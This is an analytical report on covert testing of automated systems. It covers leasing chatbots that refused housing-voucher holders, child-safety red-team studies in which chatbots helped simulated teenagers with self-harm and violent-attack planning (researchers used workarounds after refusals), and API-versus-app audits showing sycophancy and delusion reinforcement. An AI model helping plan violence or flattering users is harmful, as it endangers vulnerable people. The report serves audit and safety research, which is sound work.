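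A review of listings helped answer the second question. The alliance collected all the listings on the site in five months between August 2022 and March 2023 and found more than 4,005 that excluded vouchers, including homes in 54 places with laws against such exclusions. Homes that stayed on the site from one review to the next may have been counted more than once, and the complaint doesn't give the total number of listings needed to calculate a rate.

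By September 2023, some refusals had become vaguer. Two testers in Philadelphia were told only that they couldn't schedule a viewing automatically because of "one or more of this property's rental requirements". A real renter might have thought the problem was her income or her pets. The testers could still guess the reason because the listings excluded vouchers. If the listings had been vague too, the testers would have needed a matched partner without a voucher.

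None of these tests compared Black and white renters. The groups relied on population figures for the racial claim. In Philadelphia, about 13 percent of Black renters have vouchers, compared with 1.7 percent of white renters, so a rule against vouchers excludes Black renters at nearly eight times the rate.

The groups' calculation for Memphis is less convincing. They reported a "disparity ratio" of 96 by comparing the number of Black households with vouchers, about 7,233, to the number of white households with them, 75. But Memphis has more than three times as many Black renter households as white ones. Given that difference, a Black renter household is about 29 times as likely as a white one to have a voucher. This is still a very large gap, and a fairer measure of who the rule excludes.

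The groups filed their complaint in May 2024 with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, and reached a settlement more than two years later. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026), Tenant Turner had already removed the functions that could identify voucher holders or stop them from booking their own tours. It agreed to adopt an equal opportunity policy, set up fair housing training, and require new advertisers to certify that they comply with the law. It also paid the three groups $85,000.

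The company denied that its platform had been a tool for discrimination and argued that voucher holders could still contact landlords directly to arrange a tour. If so, voucher holders had lost only the quicker way to book a tour. But a renter who has just read that the property isn't available to voucher holders has little reason to call.

Unlike Harbor's settlement, the terms announced for Tenant Turner include no outside monitoring. A follow-up test would be easy to run, and it should continue past the booking screen, because a landlord who can no longer filter out voucher holders online may still reject them after the tour.

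### Why a few dozen tests were enough

Both groups of investigators were looking for a fixed rule in the software's written replies. When a renter reads on a screen that a home isn't available to people with vouchers, investigators don't have to infer the reason from a pattern of replies. A single-arm test is enough to document the refusal, and repeating the test at other properties can show that it wasn't one employee's mistake. The tester also told the software about the voucher, so the signal was unambiguous.

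The voucher rule in Harbor's chatbot was equally rigid. Open Communities describes the software as "preprogrammed conversational artificial intelligence" that detected voucher holders and refused them. Newer leasing chatbots often combine scripted answers with a language model. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), advice to landlords from the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that two people who ask similar questions may get different explanations. If such a chatbot wrongly refuses vouchers in one conversation out of ten, there is about a 12 percent chance that 20 independent tests will all miss the fault.

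A difference in tone or speed is even harder to prove, because it shows up only in matched pairs. Suppose a leasing service takes an hour longer, on average, to answer Jamal than Greg. If the difference in reply times has a standard deviation of four hours across pairs, an auditor needs about 125 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the delay. Testing for tone also requires blind scoring. Neither settlement shows that covert testing has uncovered such discrimination in a rental chatbot.

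### Who can sue over a test?

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Richardson had an obvious claim to standing because she wanted the apartment, whereas a tester who never intended to move in seems to have lost nothing.

The Supreme Court considered whether testers can sue in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). Havens Realty told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available near Richmond, Virginia, but told a white tester that it did. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie injured Coleman even though she expected it and didn't want to rent. The white tester had been told the truth and could not sue on that ground.

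The Court also let the fair housing group that employed the testers sue on its own behalf. The group alleged that Havens had impaired its counselling and referral service for people looking for homes and had drained its resources.

Later rulings have made both routes narrower or less certain. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Court held that people whose files the bureau had never sent to a third party could not sue for damages over the false label, because breaking a law does not by itself cause a concrete injury. The ruling did not overrule *Havens*, but a company could use its reasoning against testers. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), a disabled woman sued hotels for omitting accessibility information from their websites, though she had no plans to visit them. The Court dismissed the case as moot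 without deciding whether she could sue.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug, made it harder for organisations to establish standing to sue. The Court ruled that a group can't create an injury by spending money to investigate and oppose something it dislikes. It called *Havens* an unusual case and said the housing group there had standing because the false information directly interfered with its counselling work.

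The Court issued that ruling a month after the Tenant Turner complaint, in which the three groups cited the resources they had diverted and the damage to their other programmes. In a federal lawsuit today, evidence that the refusals disrupted a group's work for voucher holders would help more than a count of the hours it spent testing. HUD's complaint process doesn't have to follow the constitutional rule on standing, although complainants are still expected to claim an injury under the Fair Housing Act.

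Coleman was told a lie, whereas the voucher testers in the Tenant Turner case mostly received an accurate statement of the landlord's policy. The groups alleged that the software made housing unavailable, offered worse terms and published discriminatory statements, all because of race. They did not invoke the part of the Act about false statements of availability.

Spencer Fane warns landlords that chatbots could greatly increase the number of potential plaintiffs, since anyone can open a leasing chat and save the transcript. This warning may overstate the risk after *TransUnion*. It is also unclear how courts would treat automated tests. A script that sends 500 messages under invented names has no rights of its own, so the person or organisation running it must show an injury.

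### Disparate treatment or disparate impact?

To win a *disparate treatment* case, a plaintiff with standing must still show that the landlord treated people differently because of race or another protected trait. The classic evidence is a matched pair such as Coleman and the white tester. If a leasing chatbot offered tours to Greg but not to Jamal, hundreds of matched conversations could provide similar evidence. But such claims normally require proof of intent, and a landlord may not know that its chatbot treats Greg and Jamal differently.

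A *disparate impact* case doesn't require proof of intent. Under HUD's current rule, the plaintiff must first show that a policy causes, or predictably will cause, disproportionate harm to a protected group. The landlord can then defend the policy as necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose, such as avoiding the programme's paperwork and inspections. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would serve that purpose with less harm.

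In the voucher cases, the tests proved that the policy existed, and the population figures suggested whom it would harm. That might not have been enough at trial. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but required a robust causal link between the policy and the racial disparity. In 2019, in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to Dallas-area landlords who refused vouchers. The majority found that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the policy itself caused the disparity. Harbor and Tenant Turner might have raised the same defence if they had not settled.

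Investigators have a simpler job where state or local law protects voucher holders, because refusing them can break the law whatever their race. A saved transcript may then be most of the evidence. Charlotte, where one of the matched tests took place, is not among the 54 places the alliance lists as having such laws, and a federal claim of racial discrimination matters most in cities like it.

### HUD's plan to drop its rule

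In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. It argued that the rules imposed legal tests that the Act doesn't spell out and presumed discrimination from differences in outcomes alone. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD did not declare disparate impact claims invalid. HUD also could not overturn the 2015 ruling. But without a common federal test, courts in different parts of the country may demand different evidence.

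HUD received 1,109 comments on the proposed rule. In *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi (2026) used four language models to classify the 592 comments that were public by late February, and each classified most of them as opposed to the rule. The three work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also opposes it, and people who write to HUD are not a random sample of the public.

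On August 10, HUD added a second proposal, to remove its disparate impact rules for funding recipients under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It reopened the comment period until October 9, but only for the new changes (Williams, 2026, *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency’s Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*). HUD appears not to have finalized either proposal by early December, and the existing regulations remain in force until it does.

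According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD now gives intentional discrimination priority over disparate impact claims. A group with evidence like the Tenant Turner tests may therefore get less help from HUD, even though the law HUD enforces is the same. The group may do better with a state, since fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing.

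### Who pays for the tests?

HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program provides much of the money for housing tests by funding private nonprofit groups. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), groups with this funding handled over 74 percent of all US housing discrimination complaints in 2024, while HUD handled just under 5 percent. *Fair Housing Activities*, a federal spending record published by OpenOMB, lists $56 million for the programme in the 2026 fiscal year.

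It is uncertain who will get that money. On July 2, 2026, HUD invited applications under new terms. A legal complaint against HUD, published by the law firm Relman Colfax, alleges that the terms would end the main source of funding for over 100 fair housing groups and direct large sums to a few organisations that HUD favours. The plaintiffs also asked for a restraining order. HUD later gave applicants another 60 days, saying this would let a wider range of groups apply. Govly's *HUD Fair Housing Enforcement Grants for Nonprofit Organizations* (2026) lists a deadline of November 2 for the testing grants. The president's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate the programme, though Congress makes that decision.

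Earlier attempts to cut the funding had already forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The private groups and the Department of Justice handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 a year earlier. The alliance warns against reading this as a fall in discrimination. Groups with fewer staff take fewer complaints, and complaints can lead to investigations, as one did in the Harbor case.

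Testing a leasing website costs much less than sending two people across a city to view apartments, so a small group could still afford to send the messages. But the group would also need staff to choose targets, preserve evidence and follow a case for months or years. The $85,000 from Tenant Turner, which three groups split after an investigation that began in 2019, is unlikely to replace a regular grant.

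## What happens when testers pose as vulnerable users?

Testers posing as troubled 13-year-olds have got harmful answers from most of the popular chatbots they tried. Their transcripts show that these failures happen, and the larger studies estimate how often, at least for the questions the testers chose. But the best-known tests had no adult accounts for comparison, so they can't show whether the chatbots treated children differently from adults.

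### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

In July 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, opened three free ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each user and allowed up to two hours of recorded conversation per account. According to CCDH's report *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT gave its first harmful answer within 2 minutes in the conversations about self-harm and substance abuse, and within 20 minutes in the one about eating disorders.

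The study's best-known figure, that 53 percent of responses were harmful, comes from API requests rather than the teenagers' accounts. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, and 638 of the 1,200 responses were harmful. API requests carry no date of birth, and only one of the prompts states an age, although several mention school or parents. Most of the prompts therefore gave the model little or no sign that the user was 13. If the scorers judged the responses as replies to a 13-year-old, they applied a standard based on an age that the model usually had not been given.

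On the teenagers' accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful answer. Through the API, only 36 did, even with 20 attempts at each. The two tests differed in more than the user's age, so the gap doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT was less careful with 13-year-olds. In the app, each prompt came in the middle of a long conversation on the same subject. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers tried simple workarounds, and they accepted its offers of further help if these seemed likely to lead to new harmful content. CCDH also suspects that hidden instructions in the app made the model more compliant. The workarounds make this part of the study more like red-teaming than mystery shopping.

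The API figure is less precise than is usual for 1,200 responses. Twenty-four prompts never drew a harmful answer, while the other 36 drew one in 638 of 720 attempts, or 89 percent. Whether an answer was harmful thus depended mostly on the prompt, so repeating each prompt added little precision. As an estimate for similar prompts, the 53 percent figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 1,200 responses had been independent.

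Researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but CCDH doesn't report how many disagreements there were. That number would be useful because some prompts are general questions about drugs or health that a leaflet for adults might answer.

CCDH later compared 120 responses each from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to Futurism, 63 of GPT-5's responses were harmful (53 percent), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43 percent). CCDH's chief executive presented this as evidence that the newer model was more dangerous, but in independent samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time. If both models received the same prompts, a paired analysis might be more conclusive. A CCDH presentation by Kaun (2026) gives the harmful share in the original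 study as 43 percent instead of 53.

OpenAI replied that the comparison did not reflect improvements it had made in early October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on October 3 reduced undesirable responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent. It is fair to point out that the model had changed, but this doesn't contradict the findings about the earlier version. OpenAI also measured the reduction itself, using its own definition of a good response.

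CCDH also used a teenager's account to test OpenAI's complaints process. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin used OpenAI's European reporting form to report 20 harmful answers from GPT-5. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records only one reply within two weeks, which didn't identify the report it was answering. This test needs no comparison account, because users of any age can reasonably expect an answer to a report. The lack of replies doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the reports, since it may have acted on them without telling the user.

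### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

In December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested whether chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack, and they published the results on March 11, 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. The researchers wrote nine scenarios for each country, including school attacks, political assassinations and bombings.

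Each conversation had four prompts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and the last two asked for practical help. The researchers ran each combination twice and collected 720 responses, 72 per chatbot. The figure of 72 matches two requests for help in each of 18 scenarios, run twice.

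The table combines the model versions listed in MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT, Gemini, other chatbots help users plan violent attacks* with results from Gizmodo, Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* and the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

| Service | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity Search | Helped in 100% of responses |
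| Meta AI | Llama 4 | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Helped in more than half |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | Helped in more than half |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Helped in more than half |
| Replika | Advanced (free) | Helped in more than half |
| Character.AI | PipSqueak | Helped in more than half, encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Snapchat | My AI | Refused in more than half |
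| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refused in 68% (49 of 72) |

On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases. Claude discouraged it in 76 percent. That is more often than Claude refused, so a few of its replies must have discouraged violence without refusing.

Each service's 72 responses came from only 18 scenarios, so ChatGPT's 61 percent has a margin of error between 11 and 23 points, depending on how similar the responses within each scenario are. That is too wide to rank the services in the middle of the table with confidence, but Perplexity and Claude are far enough apart that their order is clear.

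### How the companies replied

The Irish Examiner reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model, but the newspaper reports no specific flaw. Some of the requests, such as asking for a map of a public building, would be innocent on their own, which could be an objection to the test. But the researchers deliberately put two warning signs before them. Claude sometimes cited the pattern of earlier messages when it refused, so a commercial chatbot at the time could connect the messages.

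Some interpretations of the study deserve the word "misleading" more than the study does. The 61 percent figure describes ChatGPT's responses to scenarios that researchers wrote to test it, not how many teenagers ask such questions. MobileSyrup overstated the evidence when it reported that many popular chatbots "encourage teenagers to commit violent attacks". Providing information is a different failure from encouraging violence, and the researchers identified only seven cases of active encouragement, all on Character.AI.

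Google gave a fuller answer. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the tests used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that the current model had responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of the prompts in an internal review. The change of model limits the result to December 2025, when Google's customers were still using the older one. Outsiders can't assess the internal review without Google's transcripts and scoring rules.

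Google also said that its current model had provided no "actionable" information beyond what people can find in a library or on the open web. The study wasn't designed to test this. The researchers could have tested it by entering the same requests into a search engine and asking scorers whether the chatbot's answers were more useful to an attacker. Even if they weren't, a user's messages about violent thoughts are a reason for a chatbot to withhold help, and a library catalogue doesn't receive such messages.

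Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the issue, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Neither company appears to have disputed the results. Testers could check their claims by repeating the 18 scenarios and adding new ones, since a company might fix only the examples it has seen.

Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, which tell users that the conversations are fictional. The disclaimers don't address the findings, because the researchers measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether users believed it was a real person, and a disclaimer doesn't make information about a real place or weapon fictional.

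### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer users an artificial friend or partner. Fixed lists of questions don't test these apps well, because an unhealthy attachment may take many hours to develop. Adult researchers from the campaign group ParentsTogether Action instead spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children, and described a pattern of deeply concerning behaviour by the chatbots.

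For its report *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, worked with mental health specialists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab on similar tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products. They concluded that nobody under 18 should use these products.

A second assessment covered the use of general chatbots for emotional support. Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) reports that researchers spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm better than before, but still rated the risk to teenagers as unacceptable because the chatbots could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions.

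Long conversations led by experts are good at finding problems that nobody thought to script. They are less good at measuring how common a problem is, because an expert who notices something worrying will pursue it. A rating of "unacceptable" also combines the evidence with a judgement about how much risk a teenager should face, so a company that fixes half the problems may receive the same rating the next year.

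In October 2025, Character.AI announced the largest change by any of these companies. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the company would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots and use age checks to keep them from opening adult accounts. The tests may have contributed to the decision, but so may allegations that minors had died after using chatbots.

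The new policy also makes the result of the attack-planning test that December harder to interpret. If the restriction was already in force, an account with a registered age of 13 should not have been able to hold the conversation, so either the restriction failed or the account was registered with a different age. Testers should therefore record the age that each service accepted, because a tester who has to register as an 18-year-old is no longer testing how the service treats a child.

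### When a user declines help

Many safety tests check only whether a chatbot recommends a crisis line or another source of help when a user mentions suicide. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) continued the conversation after that point. They tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

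The script had 15 opening messages, five at each of three levels of severity, and clinicians had adapted them from a standard suicide risk scale. The researchers ran each opening ten times with each of the 17 chatbots, for a total of 2,550 conversations.

Scoring only the first reply would have made all the chatbots look almost perfect, because 99.7 percent of first replies recommended outside help. The chatbots differed widely once the user refused that help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it at once, continuing through an average of 0.01 of ten possible refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

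Greater persistence is not always better. After the subject changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent, asked in 90.7 percent. The four Claude models rarely repeated their recommendations but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

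Some of the results are easier to judge because they can be compared with the training given to people who may meet someone at risk of suicide. That training teaches them to find out what is stopping the person from accepting help. Only 2 percent of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about this. The training also aims to connect the person with somebody else, but chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

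The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version was always less persistent. Persistence fell most in two OpenAI product lines, by about half. An improvement on a company's own measure, like the one OpenAI reported in October 2025, therefore doesn't guarantee that later versions will do better on every other measure.

Nepal and colleagues also documented their scoring more fully than CCDH did. During the test, one language model classified each reply by whether it recommended outside help, and a second model coded all the replies afterwards. Their labels for outside help matched 98.6 percent of the time. A researcher then coded 100 replies without seeing the second model's labels and matched it on 90.9 percent of judgements. The team analysed only the features on which the researcher and the model agreed well.

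The check still had gaps. Only one person coded the replies by hand, so the team couldn't measure agreement between human coders. The 100 replies came from the first 11 chatbots tested. The second model was made by xAI, which also makes one of the chatbots in the test. These weaknesses mainly affect finer judgements, such as whether a chatbot presented itself as a source of support.

The rest of the script stayed the same, so the researchers could measure how the severity of the first message affected the chatbots. When the user disclosed an intention to act, chatbots continued through 1.26 more refusals on average than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. The reported 95 percent confidence interval is 1.06 to 1.46, but it may be too narrow to cover other wordings, because only five messages represented each severity level. The audit could not measure the effect of age, because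 it ran through the API and its user had no stated age.

### Does the user's age make a difference?

No chatbot should help a user of any age plan a suicide, so a test without a comparison group is enough to prove that failure. But CCDH's claim that ChatGPT betrays vulnerable teenagers also raises the question of whether OpenAI protects children better than adults, which can't be answered if testers pose only as 13-year-olds.

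Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 50 percent of the prompts from a 13-year-old's account. If the rate for a matched adult's account is also 50 percent, the registered age made no measurable difference. If the adult's rate is 75 percent, the protections for children are working but are too weak. If it is 30 percent, something about the child's account is making the answers worse. The company would need to fix a different problem in each case, and testers couldn't tell which one from the child's results alone.

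Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, came close to such a comparison. Their software simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on scenarios written by clinicians. In about half of the conversations, a hidden instruction told the chatbot that the user was a teenager. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the safety criteria that applied without the instruction and 24.9 percent with it. (A chatbot failed a criterion if it broke it in any version of a scenario, so the rates for single conversations would be lower.)

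But the instruction that stated the user's age also told the chatbot to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and refuse harmful requests, any of which could explain the improvement. The simulated users wrote like teenagers in both conditions, so neither represents an adult. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, which may only show that chatbots follow a direct instruction to discourage it. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

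Some other studies compare ages, but with limitations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to older and younger groups, but the Replika groups have only ten and nine members. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on five consumer chatbots. When the user stated or clearly implied an age under 13, the chatbots could estimate it with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, yet none of them blocked the user, although the companies' policies generally barred children that young. The study's adult and child messages covered different topics, so it can't show how age changes the answer to the same question.

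### Adding a matched adult

The missing test would compare accounts that differ only in date of birth. An auditor could register half of them as 13-year-olds and half as 35-year-olds, in random order over the same few days, with the same country, plan and settings and no history. Each age needs several accounts because companies often test different versions of a product on different customers. With only one account per age, an auditor could mistake a difference between versions for an effect of age.

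Both accounts should send the same messages, with no mention of school, parents or work. The auditor could then repeat the test with the age stated in the first message. This gives four conditions:

| | Message gives no age | Message states the age |
|---|---|---|
| Registered age 13 | Tests the account's protections | Age is clear from both |
| Registered age 35 | Adult comparison | Adult who says so |

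If the answers differ only when the message states the age, the date of birth is probably not reaching the model or any safety filter. If they also differ when the message doesn't state it, the account's protections are having their own effect. Some companies also estimate a user's age from the conversation and may move an adult's account to the teenage version, which would hide part of the difference. The auditor should save any notice of this.

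Testers should reply to refusals by the same rule on both accounts, because persistence alone can change the answers. Mock and colleagues found that when the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by roughly 10 to 12 points in conversations without the instruction. It would also help to record the time, text and visible warnings in each session, as testers did in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), where they followed a checklist and typed prompts while logged in to a child's profile.

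Someone other than the scorers can first mask any reference to the user's age. The scorers can then rate each answer twice, once for whether it would be harmful to anyone and once for whether it would be unsuitable for a 13-year-old. Applying the second rating to the answers given to the adult as well shows what the child would have received without any special protection.

The auditor would need more prompts than CCDH's 60. If the two accounts get different results on 20 percent of prompts, the auditor needs about 155 distinct prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. With 60 prompts, each sent once to each account, the auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

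The prompts should also include ordinary requests for help, such as how to find a counsellor or talk to a parent about feeling low. Without them, a chatbot that refused to discuss mental health with anyone under 18 would get a perfect score.

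## Does testing through the API show what customers get?

Testing through the API shows only roughly what customers get. Researchers who sent identical prompts to a company's API and to its chatbot often got different results, with gaps ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to a complete change of behaviour. The chatbots usually did slightly worse than the API on standard tests but better in some other comparisons, and the direction sometimes differed between models. A tester therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

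### Between the customer and the model

Suppose a 15-year-old types a question about dieting into a chatbot app. The app picks a model to answer based on the account's plan, age and settings, a step called *routing*. The choice may also depend on which experimental version of the product the company has assigned to the account. The app combines the question with earlier messages, any memories saved from past chats, and the company's hidden instructions. A filter may block the question before it reaches the model. The model may search the web or use another tool, and a second filter may cut off its reply or add a crisis line number.

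A developer who sends the same question through the API chooses the model and writes any instructions. The request carries no registered age or saved memories, and the model normally has no tools unless the developer turns them on. Some filters may still apply. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) report in *Online Harms AI Audit* that Google runs a child-safety filter on its Gemini API, whereas OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that developers have to add.

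Outsiders can see little of this. Anthropic publishes some of the hidden instructions for Claude's apps, but for current models, according to its *System prompts*, it publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to the apps' instructions do not affect the API.

### Why testers use the API anyway

The API lets a tester send thousands of prompts automatically and choose the model and how random its answers are. To test an app, the tester must type prompts by hand, as with Rufus, or use software that operates a browser.

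Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) wrote such software for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* and found it slow. Six of the tests they wanted to use contain 28,659 questions. They sent at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or setting off checks for bots. At that pace, asking one chatbot every question once would have taken 24 days, so they used a selection of 858.

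Steel and colleagues point out that many companion apps and other products reach a model through its API. An API test is therefore better evidence of what those products' customers get than of what ChatGPT users get, although the products' makers add their own instructions and filters.

### Identical prompts by both routes

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on subjects from school science to social bias. Their procedure is a good model for anyone who wants to compare the two routes:

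1. Open new accounts on the same plan with the same settings, and send everything from the same network. Rotate the repeats among the accounts in case the company treats one of them differently.
2. Turn off memory and personalisation. Start each run with a new browser profile and each question with a new chat.
3. Turn off web search and other tools. Gemini's app didn't allow this, so the researchers began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search.
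4. Prepare the question in every app window and API session, wait until all of them are ready, and send it everywhere within seconds. An update is then unlikely to fall between the two routes.
5. Type the question instead of pasting it, because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment.
6. Ask each question five times by each route.
7. Save the whole page, remove the formatting, and score the answers from both routes by the same rules.

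These controls exclude memory, web search and a customer's own chat history, which are part of the product, so the comparison captures only some of the difference between the API and the app.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems scored lower in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Two attempts at the same question also had the same outcome, right or wrong, more often through the API (96.9 percent of the time) than in the apps (94.8 percent).

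The gap varied a lot around the average. Testing seven systems on nine benchmarks gave 63 comparisons, of which 42 showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple testing. The API did better in all but two of those 42, both involving GPT-5.3 Instant, where the app did better.

The largest gaps came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test pairs posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly with rewritten versions that put the writer in the wrong. A chatbot fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6 percent of the pairs through the API but 44.2 percent in the app. Across all seven systems, the gap averaged 11.9 points on this test and 0.3 points on school science. The modest overall average should therefore do little to reassure a tester who wants to know how a chatbot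 treats its users.

Testing through the API instead of the app can also change which system scores best. On a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9 percent). Such reversals are most likely when scores are close, so some may be due to chance.

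None of these tests compared two kinds of customer. If an app lowers accuracy equally for everyone, an API audit can still measure the gap between Greg and Jamal correctly. But the audit will be wrong if one of the app's layers affects them differently, such as a filter that wrongly flags dialect as abuse. So the 3.4 points Wang and colleagues reported is not an estimate of the likely error in a discrimination audit.

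### Trying to reproduce the app

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the apps by adding hidden instructions that circulate online and supposedly come from the companies. Agreement between the API's repeated answers fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, which made the API about as inconsistent as the apps.

Adding the instructions did not close the gap in accuracy, however, and sometimes made it much worse. On a sentence-completion test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3 percent in the app and 88.3 percent through the API, but only 63.0 percent through the API with the instructions added. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, which was also a risk in the earlier test of a copy of Rufus.

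The researchers also varied the settings that control randomness and found no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. But they tried this on only two benchmarks, both with fairly small gaps. Settings might explain more of the gap on the sycophancy test, where nobody varied them.

The two routes may also have used different models. Wang and colleagues matched model names as closely as they could, but the companies don't reveal exactly which version runs in the app. The researchers also used paid accounts, including ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, so the gap may differ for free users.

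### Conversations of 20 turns

Benchmarks mostly consist of single questions, but a small difference between routes can grow as a conversation goes on. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or wanted to explore odd ideas. They sent each of 14 opening messages to two ChatGPT models through both routes, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

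Two research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3. One reply could contain several instances, so totals could be well above 3.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour per reply | Helpful behaviour per reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
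| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its score for suggesting outside help was about 40 times as high on the website. But ChatGPT-5 was slightly more harmful and less helpful on the website. There were only 14 conversations in each group, so chance could explain both ChatGPT-5 differences.

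An API test would also have exaggerated how much OpenAI had improved its product. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by about 85 percent through the API but by about 70 percent on the website.

The researchers used two *endpoints*, the addresses at which an API serves particular models, that OpenAI provides for testing the models in ChatGPT, so the gap was not due to a careless choice of models. Routing is one possible explanation. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the API did this. If only the website rerouted conversations, some of the better replies credited to ChatGPT-4o there may have come from another model.

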